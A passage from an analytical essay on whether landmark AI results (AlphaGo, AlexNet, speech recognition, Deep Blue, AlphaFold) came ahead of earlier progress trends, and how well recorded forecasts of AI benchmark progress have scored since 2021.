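| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 4,858 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5,185 | 11.4 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

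The table gives three rates because nobody recorded the old trend in Elo points, and the conversion from stones is uncertain. Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank with about 230 points, so a gain of one stone a year is about 230 points a year, though Christiano preferred 200.

Results from the 2016 tournament suggest a lower figure than Christiano's 200 points per stone. When Crazy Stone received four handicap stones, its rating rose by 597 points, or about 150 per stone. Zen gained about 130 per stone and Pachi about 115. The handicap was slightly smaller than usual because the rules made four stones equivalent to three free moves, but even the gain per free move was at most 199 points. The KGS ranks also suggest about 150, since GnuGo at 5 kyu and Crazy Stone at 6 dan were ten ranks and 1,498 points apart. Christiano's figure is therefore moderate, and the true distance from the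 trend could be larger than he thought.

AlphaGo was far stronger than its rivals at any of these rates. Running on a single machine with eight GPUs, it won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, even though it gave each a four-stone handicap.

### How much did hardware contribute?

Brundage objects to calling this a leap mainly because AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than any earlier Go program. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs, which are general-purpose processors, and 280 GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once and suit neural networks. It had a rating of 3,168. The smallest version, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, had a rating of 2,181. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on eight, neither with a GPU.

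The smallest AlphaGo was 252 points above Crazy Stone, little more than a year of progress at 200 points a year. Brundage adds that the newest version of Zen might have matched this smallest AlphaGo. On this reading, hardware accounted for about 990 of the 1,240 points between Crazy Stone and the largest AlphaGo.

The detailed figures weaken the argument. AlphaGo's rating did not rise evenly with the number of processors. Adding a second GPU raised it from 2,181 to 2,738, a gain of 557 points, while going from eight GPUs to 280, with forty times as many CPUs, added only 278. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone, equal to about four years of progress. The one-GPU version seems to have been limited by having too little of the processor its networks needed most. It also had only two seconds per move in these tests, while Crazy Stone had five.

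Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's search without GPUs or either of its neural networks. It rated 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. With both networks and eight GPUs, it rated 2,890. The networks and GPUs together added 1,433 points, and neither could have produced that gain alone. It is difficult to say how much of the gain came from hardware and how much from method, because more GPUs would not have helped a program that had no neural networks to run on them.

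Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and effort. In March 2016 it was unclear how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on human games, but AlphaGo Zero later became stronger without them. Effort remains a good explanation for part of the jump. Between 15 and 20 people built AlphaGo, more than had worked on any earlier Go program Brundage knew of, and he compares the project's scale with that of Deep Blue. Christiano similarly thinks so much progress was possible because people had invested so little in computer Go before.

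More hardware during play cannot explain AlphaGo's improvement after the Fan Hui match. Between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero, the rating rose by 2,041 points, while the hardware shrank from 176 GPUs across many machines to four TPUs in a single machine. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues traced a large part of the improvement to network design. A newer type of network added more than 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

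Brundage's comparison, written before AlphaGo Zero existed, covers only the hardware used during play. A fully adjusted trend would also have to include the computing power used in training. The strongest AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and played 29 million games against itself.

### From six years to ten in one conversation

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, was overestimating the size of AlphaGo's jump. By his count, AlphaGo Fan was four to five stones stronger than the programs of about four years earlier, in 2012, and greater computing power during play explained one of those stones. He therefore put AlphaGo Fan roughly on the trend line. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger, so he saw no big discontinuity in beating them. He added that DeepMind's ability to find an expert with a very bad forecast should not count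 for much.

But Christiano also thought it fairer to judge the new method by its mature version, which had gained about another eight stones. This put it seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He attributed about three of those stones to computing power and suggested calling the method six years ahead of trend. He then lowered this to five years because he suspected that DeepMind's way of measuring Elo overstated the margin.

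After Yudkowsky questioned the use of stones, Christiano repeated the calculation in Elo points. He put the mature system 3,200 points above the 2012 system and the earlier rate of progress at 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 = 11 years ahead of trend

He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. He later edited the message to say that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten years, which he conceded was "a lot bigger than 5".

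He used no new facts about AlphaGo, and most of the change comes from how he converted points into years. At 230 points per stone and one stone a year, 3,200 points are about 14 years of progress. That progress took five years, so it was nine years ahead of trend. Subtracting three years for computing power gives his original six. At 200 points a year, the same gap is 16 years of progress, and he also reduced the deduction for hardware from three years to two.

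Christiano calls the later system in his comparison AlphaZero, but the paper he links to is about AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a separate program that also plays chess and shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced it two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, and the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) describes it as a generalisation of AlphaGo Zero.

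The "2012 system" is harder to identify. Subtracting 3,200 from AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 points gives 1,985, which is close to Crazy Stone's 1,929. DeepMind (2017) also shows Crazy Stone, at about 1,900, as the starting point of its chart of AlphaGo's progress. But that rating belongs to the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If this was Christiano's baseline, the 16 years of progress took less than three years instead of five, and AlphaGo Zero was about 13 years ahead before corrections.

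Starting from the real programs of 2012 gives a similar answer. They ranked one or two dan below the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so the gap to AlphaGo Zero was roughly 3,500 to 3,700 points, which puts AlphaGo Zero 12 to 14 years ahead of the trend. Christiano's figure of 11 years is a little low from either starting point. His first claim is further off. The lead of four to five stones matches AlphaGo's lead over the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so AlphaGo Fan gained it in about one year rather than four and was not on the trend line.

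Christiano was right to be cautious about the ratings at the top. Above the level of AlphaGo Lee, only other versions of AlphaGo could offer serious opposition, and a new version may beat its close relatives by a larger margin than it would beat anyone else. Games against people are the only outside check. If AlphaGo Master had been 500 points stronger than the professionals it met, it would have had less than a 5% chance of winning all 60 games, so its lead was probably larger. But with a lead of 800 points, it would have won all 60 about half the time. The games therefore cannot confirm the lead of about 1,350 points that its rating implies over a player at Lee Sedol's level.

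A cautious estimate might put Master only 500 points above Lee Sedol, who was rated about 3,500. That is still about 2,070 points above Crazy Stone, which amounts to ten years of progress at the trend rate, made in two years. Master would then have been eight years ahead of trend, or six after Christiano's deduction for hardware.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a metric that made the past look smooth. The obvious measure of playing strength is Elo, and he asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph could not be the product of hindsight because it dated from 2014. The study behind it is actually from 2013, which strengthens his reply, because no one could have designed it then to make AlphaGo look predictable. Yudkowsky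 still had a point about the units, since Christiano's estimate rose as soon as he calculated it in Elo.

He also doubted that programs had really played at 5 dan in 2012, since such ranks might depend on narrow conditions such as fast games. He called the step from 5 dan amateur to the top professional rank in four years "a HELL of a leap". Some evidence supports his doubt. Silver and colleagues warn that the version of a program that earned a rank on KGS may differ from the one on sale, and Fotland distrusted the older data. If the ranks were too high, the earlier programs had made less progress than the graph suggests, and AlphaGo's jump was larger. This problem does not affect the comparison between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone, because the two programs played each other.

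The claim of eight stones of progress beyond AlphaGo also greatly surprised Yudkowsky. He would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player could not beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones. If that is true, there is little room for improvement beyond the champion, measured in handicap stones, and the later versions of AlphaGo cannot have improved as much as their Elo ratings suggest. Christiano did not claim that they had. A difference of 1,800 Elo points means that the stronger player almost never loses an even game, and it may correspond to far fewer than eight stones. Nobody in the discussion had games that could settle this.

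Christiano and Yudkowsky still drew opposite lessons about technology in general, but Christiano's final figure for Go was much closer to Yudkowsky's view than Christiano's first figure was.

### When did the champion fall, and how far above the trend did Go end up?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol somewhat ahead of trend, but how far ahead depends on which trend one extends. Yamashita's trend line from 2011 pointed to 2015, so AlphaGo was a year late. In 2014 the usual handicap for a program against a professional was four stones. At one stone a year, the gap would have closed in 2018, two years after the match. In Elo points, Crazy Stone was about 1,570 below Lee Sedol's level at the start of 2015. At 200 points a year, it would have reached his level in late 2022, which makes AlphaGo six or seven years early.

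Coulom's forecast fits this range better than its reputation suggests. Closing a four-stone gap in ten years requires 0.4 stones a year, and programs had gained between a third and two thirds of a stone a year since 2012. He may have expected the slow years to continue. If so, the arrival of neural networks, backed by a large team and a lot of hardware, caused both his error and the break in the trend. Yamashita had extrapolated from a faster period in the same record and was correct to within a year.

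Brundage guessed that AlphaGo's reported performance was "a few years ahead of schedule", which seems about right for the date of the champion's defeat. Adjusting for hardware and effort removes much of that lead, but not all of it, because AlphaGo was strong even with only two GPUs.

The later versions were much stronger. *truth from zero* puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the human level. At the old rate, that gain would have taken more than seven years beyond the point where the champion lost. Measured from Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Zero was about 13 years ahead of the old trend before corrections and perhaps ten after them. To reach its 5,185 points steadily from 2015, programs would have had to gain almost 1,200 points a year, about six times Christiano's rate. The record is patchy and includes both a burst and a slowdown, but no plausible continuation of it comes near AlphaGo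 Zero, so the trend break is robust.

AlphaGo's rating rose in several jumps over two years, all from one laboratory. AlphaGo Fan gained 1,215 points on Crazy Stone, AlphaGo Lee added 595, Master 1,119 and Zero 327. The largest jump is worth about six years of progress at 200 points a year, so none reaches AI Impacts' ten-year threshold by itself. The combined gain passed the threshold with Master, which came after the version that beat Lee Sedol in the widely watched Seoul match. The claim that AlphaGo came a decade early is about right for AlphaGo Zero's rating in October 2017, but it exaggerates how early Lee Sedol lost.

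## What happened in image recognition, speech recognition, chess and protein structure prediction?

Go programs have a long record of ratings but only a handful of forecasts. The evidence for other well-known cases has different gaps. AlexNet won an image recognition contest that was only two years old, so there was hardly a trend to break. In speech recognition, the best-known expression of surprise came after the event. Protein structure prediction has a regular blind test, but the test's difficulty varies from round to round. Chess is the best documented, with decades of ratings and many dated forecasts.

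### Image recognition

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed every year on a part of it with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by Olga Russakovsky and the other organisers, describes the scoring metric, top-5 error, which is the share of test pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matches the label. Allowing five guesses means a program isn't penalised for also naming other objects in the picture.

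The best entry had an error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, cut the error to 16.4%. The error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011 and by 9.4 the next year, which equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only one year had passed, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of trend, which AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds to three. It reports a lead of four years when progress is measured by the logarithm of the error, and six years when it is measured by the reciprocal.

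| Year | Best error | Share of errors removed since the year before | Years ahead, raw error | Years ahead, logarithm | Years ahead, reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% | – | – | – |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% | 5 | 12 | 30 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% | 5 | 18 | 69 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 16% | 5 | 19 | 84 |
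| 2017 | 2.25% | 25% | 4 | 21 | 117 |

AI Impacts calculated the years ahead only for 2012. The later rows are new calculations with the same formula and 2010–2011 baseline. Their winning error rates come from *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), except for 2015 and 2017, where *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives more precise values.

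All of these figures depend on one earlier change, the fall in the best error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the best entry of 2010 had scored 26.6%, the earlier rate would have been 0.8 points a year and AlexNet would have been almost eleven years ahead on the raw scale. The jump is much smaller when measured against a single team's progress. The Xerox team that won in 2011 had come second in 2010 with 33.6%, so its error fell by 7.8 points in a year. At that rate, AlexNet was about two months ahead of trend.

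A ten-year jump was impossible on the raw scale. A program that made no errors in 2012 would have removed 25.8 points, or 10.75 years of progress, which would have put it 9.75 years ahead. To be ten years ahead on the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have needed an error of about 9.7%, and on the reciprocal scale about 13.3%. The absence of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence that progress was smooth.

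The contest's categories also changed between 2010 and 2011 and again before 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues still consider the years comparable, because the number of categories and pictures stayed the same. A comparison within one year avoids the problem. In the official results from ImageNet (2012), the runner-up scored 26.2% with a weighted combination of hand-built features. Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test pictures to estimate how much the scores could vary by chance, and found 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up. Chance therefore doesn't explain the gap. The best hand-built system of 2012 was also not measurably better than the 2011 winner, but we can't convert the gap into years with any confidence.

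The later contests are better evidence of whether the slope changed. The winners removed 9% of the remaining errors in 2011, between 29% and 47% a year from 2013 to 2015, and 16% to 25% a year after that. On the logarithmic scale, progress became several times faster, and although it slowed after 2015, it stayed faster than before AlexNet. By 2014 the winners were more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. On the raw scale, progress was faster than before AlexNet until 2015 and slower afterwards, because only three percentage points of error remained. The scores support both descriptions in Russakovsky and colleagues' paper, which calls 2012 a "turning point" in the text and describes a "steady reduction of error every year" under its chart.

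A Chow test can't settle whether the trend broke, because there are only two points before the break. A line fits any two points exactly, so they don't show how much results scattered around the old trend. The logarithmic scale seems the better choice because, as AI Impacts argues, cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

Part of the faster progress came from extra effort. Twenty-four teams took part in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Park and colleagues count 29 entries in 2012, 81 in 2013 and 172 in 2016. AlexNet's success had led researchers to concentrate on the method that worked, and by 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep neural networks. A trend adjusted for effort would bend less.

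Experts' expectations are harder to establish, because their doubts were about the method rather than a date. Most vision researchers thought a good system needed features designed by hand. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes Hinton as promoting neural networks for decades "despite near-universal skepticism". A skeptic in 2011 would presumably have given a neural network little chance of winning by ten points.

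The contest also produced a milestone in 2015, when ResNet became the first program to beat a trained person, with an error of 3.57% against 5.1%. The human figure is from the better of two annotators, who practised on a few hundred pictures and then labelled 1,500. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error of 19% for five people without such practice. Programs therefore went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. Someone who looked at the contest in 2011 and again in 2015 would have seen a large improvement, most of which came after AlexNet.

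Image recognition performance jumped by an uncertain amount in 2012, and its rate of improvement then changed. The change in rate accounts for more of the total gain than the jump does. Experts were probably surprised, but they left no forecasts that would show how much.

### Speech recognition

The standard metric in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The best-known test uses recordings from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), a Microsoft paper, explains that the recordings are difficult because the speakers talk informally, hesitate and correct themselves.

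*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error rate fell during the deep-learning years from 14% "just a few years ago" to 8.0%, then 6.6%, then 5.8%. The last two steps cut the error rate by 18% and then 12%, each a smaller relative reduction than the one before.

Microsoft's results show how small the steps could be. In September 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) at Microsoft reported 6.9% for their best single system and 6.3% for several systems combined. A month later Microsoft reported 5.9%. Its researchers attributed their progress to careful engineering of long-known types of neural network. None of these results looks like a jump of several years, but the 14% figure is undated, so a larger step could lie between it and 8.0%.

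Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?* claims that deep learning ended a plateau. It says object detection improved in 2012 or 2013 "after years of nothing", and speech and image recognition followed. For speech, the claim depends on how fast the error was falling before it reached 14%, which a single value cannot show. Suppose the fall from 14% to 5.8% took five years. On a logarithmic scale, the field would have ended that period at least ten years ahead of trend only if the error had previously been falling by less than about 6% a year. If it had been falling by 10% a year, the lead would be a little over three years. This calculation is new, and the five years are an assumption.

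Progress on Switchboard most likely plateaued and then sped up. This would be a change of slope, since many groups contributed gains over several years. The evidence for it is weaker than for the change in image recognition, where every contest has a date and a score.

Even the milestone Microsoft announced, parity with human transcribers, depends on which estimate of human error is used. Researchers had long cited a rate of 4%. Microsoft's team traced this figure to a personal communication, so they measured human error themselves and got 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a second set of calls. Saon and colleagues thought 5.9% "seemed rather high" and commissioned their own transcriptions to check it. By the 5.9% figure, Microsoft's system reached human level in October 2016, with an error rate of 5.8%. To reach the old figure of 4%, it still had to remove almost a third of its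 errors, which would have taken about three more improvements of the same relative size as the one from 6.6% to 5.8%.

Late Switchboard scores also make progress look slower than it was, because some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the official transcripts. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected these mistakes and changed the scoring rules, after which even commercial systems had word error rates below 5%.

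The evidence for expert surprise comes mainly from Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research group. According to Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*, he said of the 5.9% result, "even five years ago, I wouldn't have thought we could have achieved this". Shum was well informed, but he was speaking publicly about his own group's achievement and recalling what he had thought years earlier. The evidence for expert surprise in speech recognition is therefore weaker than the evidence for faster progress.

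### Chess

The Swedish Chess Computer Association gives chess programs Elo ratings based on thousands of games played on standard hardware, at the slow time limits of human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the top-rated program on this list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rise in a fairly straight line, and AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

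The largest irregularity is a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. The association moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead from its predecessor. To separate the two effects, Grace compared the Swedish list with two others whose hardware had not changed. Those lists also show large jumps when the new Rybka arrived, so the program itself was much better. The jump on the Swedish list was roughly 120 points larger, which is also how much the average program there gained at the time. The faster computer probably explains those 120 points and Rybka the rest.

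This record doesn't include the most famous chess machine, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997. Deep Blue ran on chips designed for chess, while the Swedish list compares commercial software on ordinary computers. To tell whether Deep Blue was ahead of trend, we need the ratings of other specially built machines and of programs on large computers.

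*A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) gives enough ratings of chess programs to draw a rough trend line. Hsu and his colleagues had built Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. The paper reports that the best program passed a rating of 2,000 in 1979 and 2,200 in 1983, and that Deep Thought had a rating of 2,552 in 1990. These ratings lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 50 points a year. The paper also puts Kasparov's record rating at about 2,900 on the same scale. Extended from 2,552 at 50 points a year, the line reaches 2,900 in 1997.

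Nobody seems to have published this forecast at the time, and the close agreement is partly luck. Deep Thought's more recent games suggested a strength of about 2,600, and starting the forecast from that figure gives 1996. A one-point margin in a six-game match is also weak evidence of which side was stronger. Still, there is no sign that Deep Blue came years ahead of trend.

Many people published forecasts before the match. In 1986, David Levy, an international master, extrapolated from the ratings of 1967 to 1985 and arrived at a forecast of 1994. Levy and Monty Newborn later published the answers of 43 computer scientists and strong players who attended the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Whitley, 1993) summarised both in an online discussion. The median in the table is Whitley's reading of the answers, and the mean excludes those who answered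 "never".

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted year | Error for Deep Blue's win in 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, by extending past ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Hsu | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Robert Hyatt, chess programmer | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years too late |
| Levy, answering the survey | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Survey, median | 1989 | About 2000 | About 3 years too late |
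| Survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years too early |
| Hyatt | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

Levy's trend line was off by three years. He evidently didn't believe it, since the date he gave in the survey was off by 17 years.

Hyatt's second forecast was much worse than his first, even though he made it four years closer to the event. In the 1993 discussion, he explained that he had been trying for two years to get his program to judge an isolated passed pawn, which wins some games and becomes a burden in others. A strong player can usually tell which, but the program could not search deeply enough to find out. He concluded that programs needed much better chess knowledge before they could beat a player like Kasparov. He also doubted that Deep Blue could reach its planned search depth of 14 half-moves. Studying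 this one problem closely seems to have made his forecast less accurate.

Hsu and colleagues, by contrast, were too optimistic. In the past, searching one half-move further had added about 200 rating points and required examining about six times as many positions. They planned a machine a thousand times as fast, which would let it search almost four half-moves further and gain nearly 800 points, for a rating of about 3,400. They expected it to play its first game in 1992. The machine that beat Kasparov arrived five years later and won only narrowly, so either the hardware took longer to build or the extra speed added less strength than they had assumed.

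Optimists outside the project made similar mistakes. In Compute!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer world champion within four years. Forecasters also disagreed partly because the question did not specify whether winning a single game was enough. One participant in the 1993 discussion expected a computer to win a game against the champion in 1996 but not to win a match until 2020.

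Deep Blue's win therefore surprised some experts but not experts as a group. The median forecast was about three years too late, with large errors in both directions.

An earlier chess milestone is a clearer example of expert surprise without a trend break. In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title. Kasparov was wrong by more than eleven years, yet Deep Thought's rating two years later was exactly on the line extrapolated from the 1979 and 1983 ratings. Kasparov knew more about chess than any of the programmers, but he either had not seen the ratings or did not believe they would keep rising.

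AI Impacts' series ends in 2018, soon after AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, so it contains almost no data on neural networks that evaluate positions.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called residues, that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Since the 1990s, biologists have tested computer predictions in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Teams receive the sequence of residues and predict the shape before the experimental answer is public. The hardest category, free modelling, covers proteins with new kinds of fold.

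The usual metric is the GDT_TS score, which runs from 0 to 100 (a perfect match). In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time, with a system called AlphaFold, and won the free-modelling category by a wide margin. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who also competed, estimated in the blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 contests' worth of progress in one, based on the average gain per contest from 2012 to 2016. The second-best team, led by Yang Zhang, had made almost exactly one contest's worth.

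AlQuraishi did not express AlphaFold's lead in years. The contest takes place every two years, so 1.8 contests' worth of progress is 3.6 years' worth. Two years had passed, which puts AlphaFold about 1.6 years ahead of trend. By AI Impacts' standard, this is a very small jump, far smaller than the one it found for AlexNet.

The choice of baseline matters even more for protein structure prediction than for image recognition. AlQuraishi describes progress in the decade before 2012 as almost completely flat. The 2014 contest brought a slight improvement, and the 2016 contest brought one about as large in absolute terms as AlphaFold's in 2018. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a personal blog post (automatic-ally, 2018), puts the best score at 40 in 2016 and about 58 in 2018. By these rough values, scores rose about 2 points in 2014 and 18 in 2016, an average of 10 per contest, and AlphaFold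 gained about 18 in 2018.

The next table converts these gains into years. The figures are new calculations from rounded values that a blogger took from a chart, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

| Result | Baseline | Earlier rate, points a year | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team, 2016 | 2012 to 2014 | 1 | 16 |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2014 to 2016 | 9 | 0 |
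| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2012 to 2016 | 5 | 1.6 |
| AlphaFold, 2018 | 2002 to 2016 | 1.4 | 11 |

The figure of 16 years for 2016 depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. It falls to 6 years if the 2014 gain was 4 points rather than 2, and becomes much larger if the baseline includes the flat decade, because the formula then divides by a rate close to zero. The accuracy of predictions about which residues touch each other also supports the idea that the plateau ended before DeepMind arrived. For many years, the best methods got little more than 20% of these predictions right. In 2016 the figure reached 47%, almost twice the 2014 level.

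The clearest trend break in the years before AlphaFold 2 came from academic groups in 2016. AlQuraishi observes that their advance "generated few if any headlines" and that DeepMind's publicity partly explains why AlphaFold got more attention. AlphaFold then continued at the new, faster rate. Its jump looks large in the last row only because the long baseline averages the flat years with the fast ones.

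The methods also developed continuously. When a mutation at one position in a protein often comes with a mutation at another, the two positions are probably close together in the folded shape. Academic groups had used this idea for about seven years to predict which residues touch, and around 2016 they began to improve the predictions with deep neural networks. A separate program then worked out the fold from the predicted contacts. Instead of contacts, AlphaFold predicted how likely every possible distance was between each pair of residues. From these probabilities it built a smooth function whose lowest point corresponds to the most plausible fold, and a standard optimisation method could find that point directly.

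Jinbo Xu's group had published a method for predicting distances a few weeks before the results came out, but it used a simple folding program. Zhang's team had an excellent folding program but still predicted only contacts. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, somebody might have combined distance prediction with a strong folding program by 2020. On this account, AlphaFold made two contests' worth of progress in one, which fits a lead of slightly less than two years.

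AlQuraishi credits about half of AlphaFold's improvement to its ideas and half to the engineering of its neural network. The engineering depended on a large team with enough computing power to try many designs quickly. If the trend were adjusted for these inputs, AlphaFold's lead would therefore be smaller, and perhaps there would be none. Data contributed less, because the number of known protein structures was not growing any faster than before.

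The researchers at the 2018 meeting were nonetheless astonished. AlQuraishi heard at least one of them say "What just happened?", and he describes widespread anxiety about the future of academic work in the field. Some had expected Xu's method to win. The researchers were surprised by both the winner and the margin, since an outsider had beaten every established group at the first attempt. A lead of 1.6 years was enough to surprise them partly because the contest ranks the teams and such gaps at the top had been rare.

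AlQuraishi also estimated that if the trend including AlphaFold continued, the average score might reach about 85 in four years, by 2022, and one could then call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved. He saw "no real reason" to expect this without new conceptual breakthroughs, and thought that people had left the meeting somewhat too optimistic. He leaned towards a later date.

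DeepMind returned in 2020 with a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, said that "in some sense, the problem is solved", according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi mentions that many people were making the same claim with less restraint. The breakthrough came two years before the date he had conditionally forecast, and he had doubted even that date. This was a real surprise to an expert who had stated a forecast beforehand, but it was one person's forecast and it was off by a few years.

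The size of the 2020 jump can be bounded without AlphaFold 2's exact score. The 2012 to 2016 trend gained 5 points a year and reached 40 in 2016. If AlphaFold 2 scored at least 85, the level at which AlQuraishi would call the problem solved, it was at least five years ahead of that trend. A perfect score of 100 would have been eight years ahead, so no system could have been ten years ahead on this baseline. Measured from AlphaFold's 58 points in 2018, the jump was between 3.4 and 6.4 years ahead of the same rate of progress. These are again new calculations, and they are less reliable than they look, because the difficulty of the proteins varies between contests and AlQuraishi warns against reading much into a trend of three or four data points.

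AlphaFold 2 was therefore well ahead of the recent trend, and further ahead than its predecessor had been. Whether the break counts as robust depends on how much weight one gives the baseline, which was flat for ten years and then steep for four, so nobody could have extrapolated from it with much confidence.

GDT_TS also measures only the overall shape. In 2018 AlQuraishi plotted GDT_HA, a stricter version of the score that checks finer detail, and the best results were much further from a solution. An average over the whole protein can also hide errors in the exact positions of a few atoms, which can matter more to a drug designer than either score. After 2020 the contest had more room for progress on harder problems like these than on GDT_TS. AlQuraishi said of the 2022 contest that "the low-hanging fruit has been picked", and The Decoder reported that systems built on variants of AlphaFold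 had improved significantly by then but were still less accurate than experiments.

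## How wrong have recorded forecasts of AI progress been since 2021?

In the older cases, the evidence of surprise is often a single remark, sometimes made after the event. Since 2021, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress that others can score. The forecasters usually underestimated progress on benchmarks, sometimes by a very wide margin. They also overestimated some things, and one group that expected fast progress came close on most of its benchmark questions.

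### Turning a forecast into a score

To score a forecast, we need a question with a date and a rule for settling the answer, both fixed in advance. We also need a probability, since "I doubt it" could mean 5% or 40%, and a scoring rule that turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The organisers have to define the group of forecasters beforehand, so that nobody can pick out the member who was most wrong. Harry Shum's remark about Microsoft's speech recognition result meets none of these conditions.

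The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A logarithmic score measures surprise in bits as log₂(1 ÷ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so each halving of p adds one bit.

| | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 40% |
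|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the event happens | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Surprise if the event happens | 4.3 bits | 1.3 bits |
| Surprise if it does not | 0.07 bits | 0.74 bits |

If the event happens, the forecaster who said 5% scores far worse than the other. But one outcome can't show that 5% was a bad forecast, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. Suppose each forecaster gives the same probability as before on 20 such questions. If one of the 20 events happens, the 5% forecaster's average Brier score is 0.05 and the other's is 0.17, where lower is better. If eight happen, the averages are 0.36 and 0.24.

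Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 40% likely but says 5% to sound cautious expects a Brier score of 0.36 instead of 0.24 (lower is better).

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question under a proper scoring rule. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) gives the first results.

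The forecasters expected the record on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on a video recognition benchmark and somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests image recognition on pictures altered to cause errors.

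The size of the MATH error depends on a coincidence. Google published the 50.3% result, from its language model Minerva (a neural network trained to predict text), on the day the question closed. A day earlier the record was still about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high instead of almost 38 percentage points too low.

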